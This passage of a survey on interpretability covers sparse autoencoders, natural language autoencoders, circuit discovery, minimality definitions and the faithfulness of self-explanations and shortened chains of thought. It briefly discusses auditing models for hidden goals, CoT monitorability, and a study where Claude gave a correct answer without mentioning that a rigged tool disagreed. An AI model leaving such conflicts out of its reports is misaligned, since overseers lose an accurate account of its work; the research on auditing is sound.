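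Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise or accidental correlations. The second claim goes too far, because a feature for commas or place names could be real and have nothing to do with sentiment. The method also tests features against human labels of the reviews rather than the model's output, so even the selected features may play no part in the model's behaviour. The 10% limit depends on treating feature strengths as normally distributed, which is a poor fit for features that are often exactly zero.

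### Other ways to set the size of the code

L0 counts active features but ignores the size of the dictionary they come from. A rival criterion is description length, which applies the message-length principle from earlier to SAEs. Naming one feature takes 16 bits in a dictionary of 65,536 features and 12 bits in a dictionary of 4,096. A token with 50 active features from the larger dictionary therefore needs 800 bits to name them, while a token with 55 from the smaller dictionary needs 660. The smaller dictionary gives the more concise code by description length, even though its L0 is higher. Adding specialised features so that fewer are active at once, as in absorption, therefore improves an SAE's description length less than its L0.

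In 2024, Ayonrinde and colleagues used this idea to choose both the dictionary size and L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method only compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. If the dictionary size is fixed, changing L0 also changes the error, so the method can't identify the best L0.

Researchers can also avoid committing to one L0. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained an SAE to reconstruct Gemma's activity from its strongest feature alone, then from its two strongest, and so on up to 128. The loss is the average error over all these budgets:

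$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest features. This single SAE matched or beat separate SAEs trained for 32, 64 or 128 features. Its automatic description score was nearly the same with 128 active features as with 32, while the scores of ordinary SAEs fell as the number of features rose. Researchers could therefore start with a short list of features and lengthen it without switching to a different SAE.

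Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and used automated scores instead of human readers. Their loss may also encourage blended features, because it includes the very small budgets that reward them in the two-concept example. The description scores can't rule this out, and the largest budget is below the about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest for the same model.

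### A short label for each feature

Once an SAE has produced a list of active features, each feature still needs a description. This shortens the explanation a second time, by reducing everything that activates a feature to a phrase. With tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a brief description, such as "sentiment terms". They then gave a second copy of the model the description, 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't, and asked it to identify which passages activated the feature. The score is the proportion it got right.

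Heap and colleagues mainly used a variant called fuzzing, in which they mark individual tokens and a language model judges whether the marks fit the description. In an older method that takes more compute, the model predicts how strongly each token activates the feature, and researchers compare its predictions with the real values.

Most of the ordinary passages that fit a description can fail to activate the feature even if the description scores 0.9, because the feature is active in half of the test passages but in far fewer ordinary ones. Suppose that a feature is active in 1 ordinary passage out of 100, and that the description gives the right answer for 90% of the passages that activate it and 90% of those that don't. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, it would correctly pick out 9 of the 10 that activate the feature and wrongly pick out 99 of the 990 that don't. Only about 8% of the passages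 it picked out would activate the feature.

The test is also unlikely to detect absorption. If a "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short", a researcher would discover this only if the negative examples included passages containing "short", and a random sample of 50 passages may include none.

Even an accurate label only describes when a feature is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a label can score highly whether it describes what the feature does or only something correlated with it. If a feature is active on legal documents because they are formal, "legal text" may score well until it is tested on other formal text, such as a wedding invitation. To find out what the feature contributes to the model's output, researchers have to change the feature's strength and see how the output changes.

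### Descriptions in ordinary sentences

A newer method replaces the dictionary of features with text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activity.

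The reconstruction objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They are readable because the researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised the describing model for moving too far from that style.

The second copy could reconstruct the activity almost as well after the researchers paraphrased a description, shuffled its points or translated it into French, but it did substantially worse when they cut the description to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions. The shorter or more coherent versions would be more pleasant to read, but they contained less information about the activity.

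Anthropic's announcement *Natural language autoencoders* states that the method's descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. The researchers' tests support this, although some of the gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification task. But the descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that stayed roughly constant during training.

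Šekrst and Geld argue that such descriptions can identify a state without explaining it. In their example, a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The second copy may be able to reconstruct the activity from the list alone. If so, replacing the interpretation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not lower the score. Reconstruction tests whether the description is enough to recover the activity, but not whether it is right about what the activity does.

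Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth matters to reconstruction. Deleting a single true claim increased the error more than deleting a single false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the input text, not the model's reasoning. False claims on roughly the right topic also helped more than unrelated ones, which suggests that the second copy responds to how close a claim is to the right topic rather than whether it is true.

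*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more direct test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After full training, the ordinary autoencoder captured 70% of the variation and the other captured 68%, even though 99.3% of the latter's claims were implausible given the text. The ordinary autoencoder's claims were little better. Only 7.6% were plausible, down from 21% before the main stage of training.

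This is partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained using only the final paragraph, which describes that token, captured 67% of the variation. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 are much more accurate. About 64% of their claims about general themes were plausible, compared with 24% of their claims about specific details. But the Claude autoencoder reconstructed the activity less well than the Qwen one, so better reconstruction doesn't mean the descriptions are more accurate.

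### Using incomplete features

People who use these methods can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful, as long as someone checks it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, a description of its activity suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the references to rabbits in the description to references to mice, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such a test shows the state affects the output, but say it doesn't settle whether words like "belief" describe the state correctly. That question hardly matters for a rhyme, but it matters more when an auditor wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal, because there may be no independent way to check the description.

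SAE features helped with a similar investigation. A user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activity suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and the researchers confirmed this by tracing the influence of SAE features, including one for numbers that end in 91. They needed only features that could distinguish the two answers, not a full list of the model's concepts.

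Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting the method. Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activity, and *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, still describes SAEs as a valuable tool. This defence works best for active features, since a researcher can change their strength and observe the result, and is much weaker for inactive ones. An auditor who finds that a "deception" feature is inactive can't conclude that the model isn't representing deception, because the SAE may have absorbed the concept into another feature or never learned it.

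## Circuits with as few components as possible

A list of active features shows what a network may be representing, but not how it gets from an input to an output. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. They usually want the smallest one that still reproduces the behaviour. But the smallest circuit often leaves out parts the network also uses, and one network can contain many small circuits that pass the same test. The best argument for small circuits is practical, since researchers can check them exhaustively.

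### Finding a circuit by ablation

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The paper measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

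GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier words to later ones. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated, but keeps information that all the sentences share, such as where the names appear. Setting the output to zero removes both kinds of information, and it gave noisy results.

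They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affect the final scores directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Three of the groups do most of the work:

1. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-Inhibition Heads use this signal to turn the next group's attention away from "John", the subject.
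3. Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Two more groups help detect the repetition, and another lowers the score of the right answer. The researchers found the seventh group when they ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads.

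The figure of 26 makes the explanation look more concise than it is, because it counts only attention heads. The model also has layers called MLPs between its attention layers, and the researchers left these intact. The model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first are ablated.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ a circuit and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$. Wang and colleagues proposed three scores:

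$$\text{faithfulness:} \quad |F(M) - F(C)|$$

$$\text{incompleteness:} \quad |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \quad \text{for each } K \subseteq C$$

$$\text{minimality:} \quad |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \quad \text{for each component } v \text{ and some } K$$

The first score should be small. It tests whether the circuit is sufficient, which is only one part of describing the computation accurately. The second should also be small for every $K$, meaning that the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same components are removed from both. The third should be large, meaning that each component matters once some other set of components is removed.

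Suppose a model has two identical pathways, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and succeeds if either one works. $C_1$ alone gets a perfect faithfulness score, but it is an incomplete circuit because removing $C_1$ leaves nothing in the circuit, whereas the model can still do the task with $C_2$. A complete circuit needs both pathways, but it isn't minimal in the ordinary sense because we can delete either one without breaking it. Wang and colleagues avoid this conflict by measuring each component's effect after removing others. Every part of $C_1$ matters once $C_2$ is removed, and vice versa, so the full circuit passes their minimality test.

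Their real circuit did well on the first score, with a gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference. Every head also had an effect of at least 1% for some choice of $K$. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups revealed no large gaps. But a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit is still incomplete.

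A smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's score, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Anyone choosing by size and faithfulness would have picked it over the full circuit. But it was much easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because removing components at random was enough.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" didn't have this effect. They admit that someone could have found such examples without the circuit, but the result is some evidence that the explanation describes what the model does.

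### What each kind of ablation misses

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* why standard methods lose alternative pathways. Suppose components $A_1$ and $A_2$ both feed into component $B$. In an AND gate, $B$ is active only if both inputs are active. In an OR gate, either input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately to $B$.

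Researchers can look for these connections in two ways. In noising, they run the model on an ordinary prompt and replace a component's activity with its activity on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with "Alice" in place of the second "John". In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore the component's activity from the ordinary one. In both cases, they keep the connections for which this replacement changes the output.

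Noising doesn't work well on OR gates. If a researcher replaces only $A_1$ or only $A_2$, the other input keeps $B$ active, so neither connection seems to matter. A search that deletes connections one at a time will delete whichever it tests first and keep the other, which has become essential. Denoising has the same problem with AND gates, because restoring one input isn't enough to activate $B$.

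| Gate | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | both inputs | one input or neither |
| OR | one input or neither | both inputs |
| ADDER | both inputs | both inputs |

Methods that search step by step, or that learn which connections to keep, find one of the two inputs in the difficult cases. Faster methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's effect separately find neither input. Most methods use noising, so the circuits they find will tend to omit alternatives, such as the high savings in the loan example.

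Suppose an AND gate and an OR gate, with two inputs each, both feed into an ADDER gate, making six connections. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output has five, because one input to the OR gate is unnecessary. Chen, Yang and colleagues also calculate the smallest complete circuit, which also has five connections but omits an input to the AND gate. Their definition of completeness only requires that removing the circuit ruins the model's performance, and removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate. A circuit that lacks a necessary input isn't a full account by Wang and colleagues' stricter test.

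The researchers combined noising and denoising and tested the resulting circuits, which had 100 to 5,000 connections, on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model's performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size, though both kinds reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. The combined circuits also varied less when the researchers repeated the search from 30 random starting points. With one method and 5,000 connections, pairs of noising circuits for the names task differed by an average of about 510 more connections than pairs of combined circuits.

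Inputs to OR gates nearly always came from heads with the same function, while inputs to AND gates typically came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable copies. However, the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to show that the combined circuits are better, because the circuits are equally faithful. A reader has reason to prefer the combined circuits when asking what would happen if part of the network failed, but not when checking only whether a circuit reproduces the output.

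### Four strengths of minimality

Even for circuits that only have to reproduce the output, "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four strengths and illustrate them with a small network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

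XOR ($\oplus$) gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network combines all six components with XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, so the output is always $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful here if it gives the same output as the network for every input.

| Strength | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is impossible to remove | all six |
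| Locally minimal | No single component is removable | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components is removable | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | $v_1$ |

The circuit of all six components is quasi-minimal because removing $v_1$ breaks it, but it isn't locally minimal because removing $v_6$ changes nothing. (Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example, but that circuit is also locally minimal.) In the second circuit, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves only $v_1$, which still works. The third circuit has no redundant part, but it is twice the size of the fourth.

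The smallest circuit is also a poor description of this network. Removing $v_1$ from the full network makes the output wrong for half of the inputs, and so does removing any one of $v_2$, $v_3$, $v_4$ or $v_5$. The smallest circuit can keep only $v_1$ and omit the other four components, which matter just as much, because their effects cancel when all four are removed together.

Circuits that meet stronger definitions of minimality also take more work to find. A researcher can find a locally minimal circuit by repeatedly trying to remove each component until none can be removed. The number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Checking directly for subset-minimality requires trying every combination. Hadad and colleagues prove that circuits are related to small "blocking" groups of components, and use this to find circuits with stronger forms of minimality more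 efficiently. They also use verifiers to prove that a circuit matches the model over a whole range of inputs. On image classifiers, circuits checked only on samples could fail after tiny changes.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations fit the same network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the output perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activity. These averaged about 536 per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

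They also tried starting from an algorithm, testing two for XOR with interchange interventions, the swaps of internal values used in causal abstraction. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. With the first method, no network had only one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but this effect levelled off after four tasks.

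These counts overstate the number of short explanations, because a working circuit is counted even if it contains a smaller one that also works. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also ask why a researcher should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more component. This is a serious problem for the claim that the smallest circuit is *the* explanation, because a difference of one component is weak evidence about which of two algorithms the network uses.

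Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the names task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, and both chose the right name every time. They went on to find 20 good circuits, including one with just three connections. They could forbid any one of those three and still find another good circuit.

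They argue that the model normally spreads the task over many partly redundant mechanisms, and that these circuits aren't just backups that become important after an ablation. Their results leave some doubt about this. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of chance. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the search has removed the rest of the network, in which case the intact model may not use it.

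Méloux and colleagues seriously consider the view that having many explanations is harmless if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This is enough for someone who wants to edit the model's output, but not for an auditor who needs to know whether disabling one circuit will stop a behaviour.

### Retraining a model to make its circuits smaller

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, argues for small circuits on practical grounds. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs, so a researcher can test them all. A circuit with 400 connections has $2^{400}$ subsets, a 121-digit number and far too many to test. Ordinary methods often return hundreds of connections, so Senthil Kumar retrained models to perform a behaviour using fewer connections.

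In each round, the program ranks the remaining connections by importance and cuts the weakest, at first 30% of them. A cut connection carries activity from a corrupted prompt instead of the real one. The program then trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining connections. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task stays within five percentage points and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

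Senthil Kumar tested the method on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, its circuits were smaller than those from the best standard method at similar accuracy, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without retraining the model gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. But for completing code documentation in one small model, the method kept 1,877 connections, while the standard method kept 798.

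Nineteen of the circuits were small enough to test exhaustively. Eleven contained no smaller circuit that worked, so they are subset-minimal, but they may not be cardinally minimal, because a smaller circuit could exist elsewhere in the network. Seven of the other eight had one to three unnecessary connections, and the last had 12 connections when 3 would have been enough. The smallest comparable circuit from the standard method had 68 connections, too many to test this way.

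Even minimal circuits aren't simple lists of independent causes. In every circuit tested, there was at least one pair of connections for which removing both had a different effect from the sum of removing each alone.

On the names task, the condensed circuit for GPT-2 had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The standard method found 25 of those 26, but it also included 36 others with no known role. The condensed circuit was much cleaner, but it left out nine known heads, including three of the eight backup heads, so Senthil Kumar describes it as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

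### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can also build a model with few connections from the start. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then pruned each model for 20 simple tasks, replacing the activity of each removed part with its average. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

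One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 components and 9 connections. An early layer turns the opening mark into two signals, one indicating that a quotation mark is present and the other indicating whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

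Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The pruned circuit, the full model and ordinary models of similar ability all made this error. The confirmed prediction is better evidence for the circuit than its score on the original task, because the researchers hadn't used long lists to find the circuit.

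*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the general approach. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable on their own, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

But pruning can produce a convincing circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the finding of smaller circuits on two of three tasks, then tried a nonsense task in which the next word should be "when" after a clause about a woman and "is" after a clause about a man. Ordinary stories don't follow this rule, so a model trained on them shouldn't have learned it. Yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that followed the rule with over 95% accuracy. The equivalent real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 components.

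Some pruned circuits also generalised differently from the model. Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people were of opposite genders. When both had the same gender, the full model still chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong one. These circuits apparently relied on a shortcut that works only when the genders differ. Drori replaced removed activity with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced it with its average. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones. Drori criticises the pruning method, not the training of models with few weights.

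A comment on Drori's post suggests why this happens. In a large network, a search can choose which parts to remove so that the resulting errors cancel, as they do in the XOR example. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the supposedly unnecessary parts to ablate, so that a circuit can't survive by depending on one convenient set of removals. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares pruning with and without this safeguard. Without it, the pruned graphs often did much better at the task than the model, with close to 100% accuracy. A faithful circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes, so this is a sign that pruning had built something new. The paper argues that the same problem probably affects a large share of published circuits.

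Small circuits can turn up even in untrained networks. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the fewest weights that could predict each next token from the current token alone. In a billion-parameter model, 0.17% of the weights were enough to match these predictions closely. They also found such subnetworks in randomly initialised models, although the match was worse. In trained models, removing the subnetwork badly damaged performance, which is evidence that the models used those weights. Gao et al. and Senthil Kumar report similar removal tests for their circuits.

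### Whether the circuit describes the original model

Circuit Condensation alters the model with an adapter, and Gao and colleagues train a new one, so in both cases the circuit explains a different network from the original. As with heatmaps after adversarial training, a short explanation of the new network may not be true of the old one.

Senthil Kumar replies that the condensed circuit gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples (the median over all runs). It also predicted the original model's mistakes better than an ordinary circuit of the same size. Given one example that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the condensed circuit correctly distinguished them about 89% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary circuit. However, this test was possible for only 11 combinations of task and model. Nearly all of the condensed circuit's connections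 also appeared in the larger circuits that the standard method found in the original model.

This is good evidence that the condensed circuits use connections that mattered in the original model, but weaker evidence that they use them in the same way, because the adapter learns to match the model's outputs rather than its computation. Wang and colleagues' algorithm predicts that replacing the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads will flip the answer. When Senthil Kumar tested this in one experiment on the names task, the answer flipped in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% when the same connections were changed in the original model. The condensed circuit therefore follows the simple algorithm more closely than the original model does.

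Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, show that retraining can change the roles of components. They trained GPT-2 small further on the names task. After three passes through the data, one of the backup heads was acting as a Name Mover Head, and its direct contribution to the answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. They found no new kinds of mechanism, even after 100 passes. So a circuit found in a retrained model may have the right kinds of steps but not the components that carry them out in the original model.

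Gao and colleagues tried to connect their sparse models to ordinary ones more directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one to the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models' signals correspond to some extent, but not that the models have the same circuit.

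Developers could avoid the problem by deploying the altered model, since the circuit would then describe the system that people use. But Circuit Condensation raises perplexity on new text by a median of 9%. The drawback is much larger for weight-sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

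### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

For larger models, researchers often trace features instead of heads or weights. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder and imitates the layer's computation using a few active features. An attribution graph then shows how these features influence one another and the output for a particular prompt. The full graph is too large to read, so they prune it.

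The transcoders never imitate the layers perfectly. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers fix the attention patterns at their original values and add a correction for each layer's error. The result can match the original model exactly on that prompt, but it is built to match, so this doesn't show that the features explain the behaviour. Two scores measure how much the graph relies on the corrections. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of the influences on each part of the graph that come from features or input tokens rather than errors, giving more weight to parts that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of paths from input to output that pass only through features.

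*DifFRACT* (2026) selects 86 targets inside a text-to-image model, some in the part that handles text and others in the part that handles the image. It then calculates how much of each target's activity different sources account for in the pruned graphs.

| Source | Text targets | Image targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Inputs | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Errors | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Weak connections left out of the graph | 0.7% | 7.5% |
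| Parts removed by pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

For image targets, the features accounted for less than half of the activity. Most of the gap came from errors in imitating the layers and only a small part came from pruning, so restoring every pruned connection would leave most of the gap.

Other graphs lose more when researchers shorten them. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Marks and colleagues found that about 100 features explained most of a small language model's behaviour on grammar tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But the circuits they interpreted, which were short enough to read, were smaller and much less faithful. Their faithfulness was 0.21, where 1 would mean reproducing the behaviour fully.

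Full replacement models can do much better. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. This result is for the complete set of features, so it doesn't show how well a pruned graph would do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that changing the replacement model should also have the same effect as making that change in the original.

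Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the pruned circuits, because researchers don't prune them to maximise performance on a task. But transcoders can be unfaithful too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies transcoders whose features can contribute directly to many later layers. In a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. A post about the same work reports evidence of this in real language models. For example, a model might answer a question about a book by first identifying the author and then recalling where the author was born, while the graph could show a direct link from the title to the birthplace. The graph would be shorter and would predict the right answer, but it would wrongly suggest that changing the network's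 representation of the author would have no effect.

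## Written explanations and reasoning that have been shortened

Language models can explain their answers in words when asked, and many also write out their reasoning before they answer. People can shorten an explanation by asking for a brief one, and developers can shorten the reasoning by training a model to use fewer tokens. A brief explanation mentions fewer irrelevant factors but also misses more relevant ones. Training for brevity often makes the reasoning a worse guide to the model's other answers, mainly because those answers become less consistent. Outside influences on an answer usually stay visible in the text unless it is severely shortened.

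### Asking for a shorter explanation

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, treat an explanation as a classifier that should mention the factors that influenced the answer and leave out the rest. To test a factor's influence, they insert one adjective or adverb into a question and ask it again. In one example, the model Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether "An older man is outdoors" follows from a description of a man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building. It gave a probability of 99.8% to the answer that the description doesn't give enough information to tell. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to "yes". Its new explanation cited the sweeping and didn't mention "greyish".

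Over many insertions, the hit rate $h$ is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of uninfluential words that they mention. Naming more factors tends to raise both. An explanation that repeats the whole question has a hit rate of 100%, so an earlier test that counted only hits would give it a perfect score. Siegel and colleagues therefore use the correlation between influence and mention:

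$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h - f)}{\sqrt{(kh + f)\,(k(1-h) + 1 - f)}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of influential insertions divided by the number of uninfluential ones. Repeating the question no longer helps, because a score above zero requires mentioning influential words more often than uninfluential ones.

But the correlation can be higher for either concise or comprehensive explanations, depending on how many of the inserted words are influential. Suppose concise explanations mention 50% of influential words and 10% of the others, while comprehensive ones mention 90% and 50%. The gap between the two rates is 40 points for both types.

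| Insertions that change the answer | Concise | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 98% | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Random insertions rarely change an answer. On one of the three sets of questions, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. The model got higher correlations when asked for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones. This difference comes largely from the rarity of influential words, which makes false alarms lower the correlation more than misses do. It is therefore weak evidence that concise explanations are more faithful.

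To remove this effect, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for a model that mentions factors that influenced its answer no more often than factors that didn't. The two styles in the example above are points on one curve with an area of 0.78. Neither is more faithful, so a reader can choose between them based on whether a missed factor or an irrelevant one would do more harm.

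Across the 75 models tested, larger models in the same family mentioned more of the influential words at a given rate of false alarms. Asking a model for more detail mostly increased both the share of influential words it mentioned and its rate of false alarms, while asking for less mostly reduced both.

The test counts a word as mentioned even if the explanation calls it irrelevant. It also misses redundant reasons, such as the savings in the loan example, because adding a second sufficient reason doesn't change the answer. Siegel and colleagues point out that their questions involve everyday common sense, where a capable model's real reasons are probably the ones a person would find plausible. The improvement with size may therefore not extend to cases where a model's real reasons are different from those.

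Self-explanations also helped observers in the study by Mayne and colleagues, but the benefit grew with model size in only some families and showed no clear trend among commercial models.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about how that process works, and that existing faithfulness tests don't suit such explanations. The first point doesn't undermine the insertion test, which doesn't require the model to observe itself and checks only whether explanations are more likely to mention inserted text when it influences the answer.

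*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns the same idea into a training method that rewards a model for mentioning an inserted factor if and only if the factor changed the decision. The reward penalises padding as well as omission, so it favours neither short nor long explanations as such. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measures could learn tricks, such as mentioning only adjectives and adverbs.

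### Three ways to train for shorter reasoning

Chains of thought often run to thousands of tokens, and developers pay for each token. Some methods shorten finished chains and train a model to imitate the result. For example, in *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) find sentence patterns that recur across many chains and shorten each pattern once. They judge the method by accuracy, length and the resources needed for compression. These measures can't show whether the shorter text still reflects how the model reaches its answers.

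*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours those that earn a higher reward. It compared three rewards, where $y$ is the model's response, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

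ThinkPrune sets a fixed limit $L$ and cuts off any response that reaches it:

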